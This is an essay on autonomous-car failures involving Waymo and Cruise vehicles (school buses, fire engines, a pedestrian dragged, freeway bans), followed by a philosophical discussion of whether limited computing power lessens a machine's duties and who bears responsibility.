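|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Recognising a duty, then settling a conflict | Whether one fault explains every case |
| Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, January 2026 | Recognising a duty (a remote worker's mistake) | The official cause |
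| Cruise car blocks a fire engine, April 2022 | Having the right duty on record | What the software calculated |
| Cruise car and fire engine collide, August 2023 | Recognising a duty | How much warning the car had |
| Waymo cars stall in a power failure, December 2025 | Recognising a duty (too few people to confirm it) | How often this blocked traffic |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | Recognising a duty | Little about the main cause |
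| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Recognising a duty or settling a conflict | Which of the two |

### School buses in Austin

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. After a television station showed a video of this, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened the investigation it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's first explanation, that the lights and stop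 sign were not visible from the car's angle.

Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, where cameras on the school buses record passing cars. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November about 19 incidents that the school district had documented. In one, the car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district's count reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), and no car hit anyone in these incidents.

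Waymo gave a fuller explanation in its December recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features that stop a car getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and would then drive on to get out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which Waymo had already repaired between 5 and 17 November.

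On this account, the software made two errors. It applied the duty to get out of the bus's way, even though a driver who is picking up children is not trying to go anywhere. It then let this duty override the duty to stay put, which the law would not have allowed even if the bus driver had been in a hurry.

Waymo's features for priority vehicles existed before the fault, which the company traced to a release of 20 August that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A shortage of computing power seems an unlikely cause, because Waymo's earlier predictions had not caused this problem and the company repaired the cars with new software alone. This holds even if, as someone who thinks that duties overload machines could argue, a car's predictions are generally rough because exact ones would take too long.

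The case is awkward for the view that engineers can write down and rank every duty. Waymo's engineers could have checked the rule about priority vehicles and found it unchanged, because the change was in the predictions that triggered it. But once they had found the cause, they could correct the order of the two duties within weeks, which would probably have been harder with a driving policy learned entirely from data. The case gives more support to a short list of duties, because a car with no duty to get out of a bus's way would have had no reason to drive on.

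The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, fewer than the 19 incidents in Austin alone, although not every incident leads to a citation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta have counted nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

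Cars also kept passing buses after the repair. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a wide street in Austin. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

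This car had plenty of time, and it did roughly what defenders of good-enough decisions recommend when it detected a doubtful case, stopped and asked for help. The human helper made the mistake, though the car's software might be partly to blame because it needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's count, in which at least 19 of 24 violations had happened by 24 November, so NHTSA is presumably counting later incidents or ones in other cities. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

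The November repair therefore did not end the violations, although later changes may have. If the car of 12 January is typical, the repair may have ordered the two duties correctly, as Waymo promised, and other cars may have passed buses because they or their helpers did not recognise the signals.

### Emergency vehicles in San Francisco

Early one morning in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine pulled into the opposite lane to get around a double-parked garbage truck. An empty car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was coming the other way. The car stopped and did not move, and the fire engine got through only when the garbage truck's driver ran back to move his truck. Cruise told *Wired* that its car had correctly yielded and had contacted a remote worker.

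In a sense Cruise was right. If the software's duty was to stop for emergency vehicles, the car kept it. The fault then lay in how the duty was written, because the fire engine needed room and a human driver would probably have reversed. But Cruise did not publish the car's calculations, so the software may instead have considered reversing and rejected it as unsafe.

By August 2023, the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. In one, a Cruise car with a green light entered a junction and collided with a fire engine that was using the wrong side of the road to get past a red light. Cruise said its car had detected the siren and the fire engine, but that the engine's position in the oncoming lane made its path harder to predict. As with the school buses, the car had a duty to make way but did not recognise in time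 what that required.

That same month, the fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise answered that its video showed enough room for the ambulance to pass. Neither account explains why the cars stopped, so outsiders cannot assign the case to any of the four steps.

The closest case to an overload occurred in December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm this, and that so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed. The delay came from a shortage of workers rather than computing power.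 German law also relies on human supervisors when a car can proceed only by breaking a traffic rule, and they could also be too slow to respond if a whole fleet needed them at once.

Cars have also driven on when they should have waited. On 6 November 2026, police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic when a Waymo car tried to pass them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo has not published a cause. The software may not have recognised the manoeuvre, or it may have had no rule about it, and the video does not show which.

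### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her beneath it. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent added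 that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The fault was again in recognising which duty applied. Clearing the road after a minor bump is sensible, since a stationary car can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them stationary after such a collision, which did not require faster computers or fewer duties.

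The crash also weakens one argument for a short list of duties, which is that designers can prepare a response to a definite event such as an impact. Cruise had prepared one, but the car responded wrongly because its software misclassified the impact. If the car had been programmed to stay put by default unless it could establish that nobody was underneath, the same error would have done much less harm.

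Quinn Emanuel also examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. Employees had tried to play regulators the full video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the employees had set out to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits before the firm reported its findings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

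### Notices, recalls and bans

Until recently, California police could do little when a driverless car broke a traffic law, because a ticket had to go to a licensed driver. In 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the DMV then reviews the incident. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

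The notice carries no fine, but if the company cannot correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated cars, argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, but that counting its violations may be enough to make it improve.

The same rules, which the DMV describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can also draw an electronic boundary around an emergency, and companies must direct their cars to leave the area within two minutes. This makes part of the duty not to obstruct firefighters much easier to compute, because a car can compare its position with the boundary without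 recognising a fire scene. The boundary does not help a car that meets a fire engine still on its way to the fire.

The DMV has already used its power to restrict a fleet. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, in which Waymo wrote that its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the duty to keep out or let another duty override it.

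Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from every freeway in California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The order has no end date, and before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company has also suspended freeway trips in other states, but it still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

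At the federal level, NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls. The NTSB can only make recommendations, though companies usually follow them.

### Breaches that nobody reports

Whether a failure becomes public depends largely on who sees it. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and in January 2026 NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car after one of these reports said it had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and the car had braked hard, so it may not have breached any duty. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone is a clear breach, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a crash report. NHTSA learned of this problem from television and wrote that other such incidents had probably happened earlier. Austin's high count may be partly due to the cameras on its buses.

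The number of violations is also hard to interpret without the number of buses the cars met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure and a brief explanation of the decisions behind each violation. In public, Waymo has said only that its cars deal with thousands of school buses a week. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo also pointed out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so this does not show who is more careful.

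Most of the explanations come from the companies, which have a reason to blame a fault they have already repaired rather than one they can't repair. The cases are still good evidence that cars can miss duties for reasons that faster computers would not fix. They are much weaker evidence that overload is rare, because a sensible designer makes an overloaded car slow down or stop, and people seldom report a car for being slow.

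Suppose a fleet's planners run out of time 1,000 times in a year and misread a situation 50 times. If the cars slow down harmlessly in 990 of the cases where time runs out, only 10 become public, while 40 of the 50 misreadings might. Four out of five public failures would then be misreadings, even though running out of time was 20 times as common. These numbers are invented, but the companies have published nothing that rules out similar ones.

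California now requires companies to report hard braking and cars that become immobile, which should reveal some of these cases. These requirements don't cover a car that spends an extra half-minute behind a cyclist because its planner cannot reconcile two duties, and probably nobody will complain about the delay unless it holds up an ambulance.

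## Whether limited computing power reduces what a machine owes

Suppose a car's planner runs out of time, and the car stays behind a cyclist for half a minute while an ambulance waits. A faster computer would have found a gap between parked cars to pull into. Either the car failed in its duty to make way, or it had no duty to find a gap it could not find in time. In *Ethics on Edge* (2015), van Ackeren and Kühler set out the two main reasons philosophers give for thinking a moral claim on a person might not hold: it demands too much of her, or she cannot do what it demands. Neither reason applies to a machine in quite the same way.

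### Who bears the cost

The objection that morality is too demanding depends on the agent having something to lose, so it does not apply to a machine with no interests of its own.

Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that designers can and should avoid building machines that suffer, long for higher status or fear extinction, so nobody has to settle whether machines are conscious. A machine would then lose nothing by serving people. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, arguing that an AI system's moral status depends mainly on whether it is a person, and that current systems seem capable of being reasonable (willing to live with others on fair terms) and rational (able to pursue aims of their own). If so, a system might have claims of its own even if it felt nothing. But software that only scores paths for a car is a weak candidate for personhood.

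A car that fulfills its duties can still burden people. Its passenger and the drivers behind may have to wait, and its buyer pays for the computer. These burdens can outweigh a duty, as any other reason can, but they do not give the car a special permission to refuse it. Scheffler argued that people may give extra weight to their own losses, but this does not apply to a car because it has no losses of its own. Its designers could give extra weight to the passenger's losses instead, since the car works for her, but that would not permit the car to squeeze past a cyclist because she is late, just as it would not permit a chauffeur to do so.

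The makers can make the traditional objection that a duty demands too much of them, because they are people with something to lose. The objection is sometimes weak. A better computer that adds $2,000 to the price of a taxi that will drive 400,000 kilometres adds half a cent per kilometre. A requirement that doubled the price of the taxi would be harder to defend, especially if it kept people in more dangerous cars. Sobel's point about the two kidneys also applies here, because an objection based only on the makers' money leaves out the risk that a cheaper computer imposes on the cyclist.

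### What "can" means for a car

"Ought implies can" is the principle that an agent has a duty to do something only if it is able to do it. People often credit the principle to Kant, though it is much older. Van Berkel and Lyon's *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes ten versions of it. The table applies four of them to the duty to pull over for the ambulance.

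| What the duty implies | What must be true of the car |
|---|---|
| Actual possibility | It is still possible for the car to end up out of the way |
| Ability | Some choice open to the car would guarantee this |
| Control | Another choice would guarantee that it stays in the way |
| Normative ability | The car *ought* to have a choice that gets it out of the way, even if it has none |

In their notation, the version about ability is ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ, which means that if φ ought to be the case for agent i, then i has an available choice that ensures φ. The formula leaves out the work of finding that choice. If steering into a gap would clear the road, the car "can" pull over, even if its planner would find that option two seconds too late. In the same sense, anyone can open a four-digit bicycle lock, because one of the 10,000 codes will work, but someone who does not know the code and tries one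 per second could need almost three hours.

In ordinary use, being able to do something usually includes knowing how to do it. Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, lists missing knowledge, phobias, a bad cold and a lack of official authority among the things that can prevent a person from doing what she ought to do. He notes that even defenders of the principle that "ought" implies "can" disagree about which of these count as inability. We therefore cannot tell from the principle alone whether a computer's slowness removes a duty.

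Kühler thinks the principle is about fairness. Some philosophers hold that the meaning of "ought" includes "can", just as the meaning of "bachelor" includes "unmarried". He replies that a married bachelor makes no sense, whereas people easily understand a demand that someone cannot meet. A demand sets a standard, and a person's inability to meet that standard does not change it, but her inability is a reason to think the demand is unfair to her.

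If Kühler is right, the principle protects a car much less than a person, because nothing can be unfair to a machine that has no interests. Kühler also gives a practical reason for dropping impossible demands, which is that they cannot guide anyone. This reason does apply to machines, since telling a planner to finish a search in a tenth of a second is useless if the search takes a minute. However, Kühler allows that a demand can still be useful if the agent may become able to meet it later, so an instruction that is impossible for this year's car may be a sensible specification for next year's.

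He also distinguishes inabilities by their cause. A driver who runs a red light because worn brakes failed by chance may deserve no blame, but one who sabotaged the brakes in order to be unable to stop certainly does. A car's computing limit lies somewhere between these cases, because nobody sabotaged the computer, but people did choose it and how fast the car would drive with it.

### Buying computing time with speed

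At a lower speed, a car travels less far while it computes and needs less distance to stop. Suppose an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car can search for a better option than an emergency stop until the last moment when braking would still stop it in time.

| Speed | Travel in 0.1 seconds | Travel in 1 second | Braking distance | Time before it must brake | Time for a 5-kilometre trip |
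|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.4 metres | 13.9 metres | 19.3 metres | 0.4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 30 km/h | 0.8 metres | 8.3 metres | 6.9 metres | 2.2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 20 km/h | 0.6 metres | 5.6 metres | 3.1 metres | 3.9 seconds | 15 minutes |

Slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour gives the car more than five times as long to compute, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The slower car also has fewer plans to consider. It can stop in 1.7 seconds instead of 2.8, so a plan that ends with the car at rest is about a second shorter. In the earlier example, where the car chooses among five manoeuvres each second, planning one second less divides the number of plans by five.

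The company would need a computer about five times as fast to do as many calculations in the time available at 50 kilometres per hour. It can therefore either use faster hardware or have its cars drive more slowly. Driving more slowly adds four minutes to a 5-kilometre trip, or about 6,700 hours a day for a fleet that makes 100,000 such trips daily.

The car has to slow down before the obstacle appears. In Kühler's example, a speaker who has to present a paper next week ought to prepare it this week, and if she deliberately does not, she cannot excuse herself on the day by saying that she has nothing to present. Likewise, a car that drives at 50 kilometres per hour past parked vans that might hide a child may have too little time to respond when the child steps out, but this does not excuse it, because it had already failed by not slowing down.

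Slowing down does not give a car more time to work out every duty, though. Suppose the ambulance is 100 metres behind and travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. It will reach a car driving at 50 kilometres per hour in 36 seconds, a car driving at 30 in 12 seconds, and a stopped car in 6 seconds. A car that slows down to work out how to make way therefore has less time before the ambulance reaches it. For this duty, the makers would need to provide a faster computer, earlier detection of sirens or a simpler rule.

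### Whether the duty lapses, stands or falls on the makers

The most lenient answer is that a duty lapses when the car cannot compute what the duty requires. Stenseke's moral tractability thesis, from *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, is a computational form of "ought implies can". He compares it with the philosopher Owen Flanagan's principle that a moral theory should require only decisions and behaviour that are possible for "creatures like us". *The Overdemandingness of AI Ethics* (Dywer, 2023) applies the same reasoning to demands on AI. Dywer argues that nobody can guarantee that decision systems based on deep learning are trustworthy, or make their workings clear to most ordinary people, so nobody has a moral obligation to do either.

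The best argument that limited computing power reduces a machine's duties is that a duty beyond anyone's ability gives no guidance and would condemn every machine equally, however well it was built. But Dywer's examples are things she thinks nobody can do, however much they spent, whereas a company can buy a faster processor. If duties lapsed whenever the computer was too slow, a company could reduce its cars' duties by fitting cheaper computers. A pedestrian would then have a weaker claim on a cheap car than on an expensive one, although both could injure her equally badly. More plausibly, a duty lapses only when nobody could reasonably have removed the limit.

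Another answer is that the car still has the duty but has an excuse for failing to meet it. Kühler explains that an excuse removes the blame for failing to meet a demand, whereas a justification removes the demand itself. This answer is better for the patient in the ambulance because it recognises that she had a claim the car did not meet, which gives somebody reason to investigate and improve the car. On Stenseke's thesis, the excuse fails if the car had every resource it needed.

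It is difficult to treat limited computing power as a machine's excuse, because only an agent we could otherwise blame needs one. In *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby define a moral agent as one that can take responsibility for its actions, and they think present machines cannot. Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, argues that we do not understand machine agency well enough to judge a machine's guilt or to blame it effectively. He suggests a kind of responsibility that aims more at understanding than at blame. An inquiry with that aim could judge the car's conduct against its duty without deciding whether to excuse the car. The car's maker might also cite the slow computer to excuse itself, but the excuse is poor if the maker chose that computer to save money.

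Bryson places the responsibility on the makers. She argues that because people decide when and how to create a robot, blaming it for what they designed it to do would be a way of disowning the design. Someone whose dog or car kills a child has not committed murder but may be guilty of negligence, and Bryson thinks the same should apply to robots. She also accepts that "ought does require able", but treats this as a limit on what people should try to build. She says it rules out sets of rules that no machine could compute, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

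The strongest support for this view is that the makers have far more time than the car. Six months contain about 158 million planning cycles of a tenth of a second. Even that is not enough to work out every scene in advance. In the hardest version of the earlier example, planning one second further ahead multiplies the number of checks by 135, so 158 million times as much computing time would extend the plan by less than four seconds. Because the makers cannot carry out the car's duty in advance, they have a different duty, to choose a computer, a speed limit, an area and a default response that will rarely leave the car without enough time.

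The makers may also fail to foresee a problem. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible for such harms. Bryson argues that engineers understand the principles of machine learning well enough, and that designers are still responsible for watching for surprising behaviour and accounting for it. This argument is more convincing after the first surprise than before it. Waymo could perhaps say that nobody had expected its cars to pass a stopped school bus the first time it happened, but by the twentieth time it could no longer say so.

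It seems right to place the duty on the makers when they chose the car's limits. This works best if the car's duty is also kept as a standard, because engineers need to know what a car should have done to judge whether they prepared it well enough. The makers can then object that the standard is too demanding for them, so the dispute is again about people, who have something to lose.

### Good acts that go beyond duty

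A supererogatory act is good to do, but nobody has a duty to do it. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives the example of jumping into a stormy sea to save someone from drowning. Dorsey (2013) quotes John Rawls's view that such acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself".

This account leaves almost no room for supererogation by machines. If a rescue robot has nothing to lose in the storm, it has a duty to go in. Pengelly argues that human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another, and that machine supererogation, if it is possible at all, would need a very different basis.

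A driver is allowed to pass a cyclist with a puncture if stopping would inconvenience the driver. That excuse doesn't apply to an empty automated car, which has no interests of its own. Each good act the car could perform, including the ten in the earlier example, therefore becomes a duty unless the burden on other people outweighs it. As a result, the car has more duties to take into account than a human driver does.

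One reply is that optional acts need not involve sacrifice. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* argues against the common claim that every supererogatory act does. For example, a car could wait to let another driver out of a side street. Waiting may involve almost no sacrifice, but the other driver has no right to it, so designers who leave this courtesy out may wrong nobody. They could also point out that considering favours takes computing time from stricter duties. If a planner has 100 milliseconds and usually finishes its required checks in 70, it could spend the other 30 looking for favours and drop the search on a busy street. That would keep the favours manageable, but the car would be following its designers' priorities rather than being generous.

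Good acts that require a large sacrifice raise the opposite problem. *Accounting for Context* describes an automated car in a tunnel that could swerve and slide along the wall, at some risk of injury to its passenger and of serious injury to the pedestrian nearest the wall. A person who jumps into the sea risks her own life, but this car would be risking other people. The passenger might agree in advance to bear such risks for strangers, in which case the generosity would be hers, but nobody has asked the pedestrian. So a machine has less excuse than a person for omitting good acts that require little sacrifice, but it also has less right to perform those that require a lot.

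### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

Human drivers forgive one another many small breaches, such as stopping with the front wheels over the line. Dywer objects that AI ethics appears to hold AI, and the people who design and use it, to higher moral standards than people apply to each other. Some would answer that AI is more powerful than an ordinary person, but she replies that it is then odd to judge AI by theories "designed for less powerful human beings".

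Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, think that machines could behave better than most people and even serve as role models, because designers can leave out the bias towards oneself and one's own group that evolution gave people. They add that people can look at ethics afresh when they consider how a machine should treat them. This may also explain why the standard rises, since people who write a rule for cars only have to put up with its effects on traffic, whereas they would have to follow a rule for human drivers themselves.

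A fleet is also easier to correct than a human driver. One change to its software makes every crossing the fleet uses safer, whereas a driver who learns to stop behind the line makes only her own crossings safer. Preventing a small breach may therefore take much less effort per crossing, which is a good reason to expect more of a fleet.

The best reason for leniency is that a strict standard can harm other people. Suppose human drivers cause 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres and an automated fleet would cause 7. If regulators kept the fleet off the road until it could achieve 2, there would be three extra serious injuries for every 100 million kilometres that people drove in the meantime. The Andersons' own rule could cause a similar delay, because they would not let machines act autonomously in any area where people disagree about the ethically correct behaviour. The specialists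 whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the correct behaviour in a case involving one cyclist.

Parthemore and Whitby criticise attempts to give machines strict rules that anticipate every circumstance. Even people, who clearly are moral agents, cannot meet the standard such rules set. They say that nobody should hold machines to a higher standard than human beings can achieve, but they conclude that people should use the high standards proposed for machines to raise their own. These claims are consistent, because people can achieve more than they usually do. For instance, Parthemore and Whitby think that people excuse themselves too easily for failing to act, and they doubt that the difference between acting and failing to act justifies this. They would probably not excuse a car for blocking an ambulance on the grounds that it did nothing.

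The proposal is fairer than a demand for perfection, but it does not show which small breaches to forgive. People forgive a tired driver partly to spare her hardship, a reason that does not apply to a car. Some tolerance is still needed for faults that the car's makers could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, such as misreading a scene unlike any in its tests. A sensible standard might therefore be stricter than the human one about following too closely and more lenient about misreading unfamiliar scenes. A pedestrian could still object to the leniency, since being hit hurts as much when a car has misread the scene as when a driver is impatient.

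Dywer also asks whether theories made for human beings suit machines at all. She rejects giving up questions about motives and deliberation and checking only outward compliance, which is what she thinks business ethics has done. She would rather extend existing concepts or create new ones, such as one stronger than reliability but weaker than trust. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, is more hopeful about a shared theory. He thinks an account of agency that covers both people and machines could improve ethics for both.

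Pengelly gives a reason to examine each concept separately. He argues that people sometimes benefit from pursuing a moral ideal they can never reach, but that this benefit depends on limits of human thought that machines do not share. A driver who resolves never to put anyone at risk may become more careful, but a planner that treats zero risk as a strict requirement will reject every path that involves moving.

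The human habit of treating moral rules as fixed may also suit machines. Bryson describes a problem called dithering, in which an agent with several goals switches between them so often that it achieves none. Early computers had a similar problem when two programs needed most of the same memory, and the machine spent most of its time swapping them in and out. Bryson suggests that people may treat their moral rules as fixed and ancient partly to avoid dithering. A car that reconsidered every duty ten times a second could also dither, edging aside for the ambulance in one planning cycle and back towards the cyclist in the next. It would do better to commit to one manoeuvre for a few seconds unless something dangerous changed.
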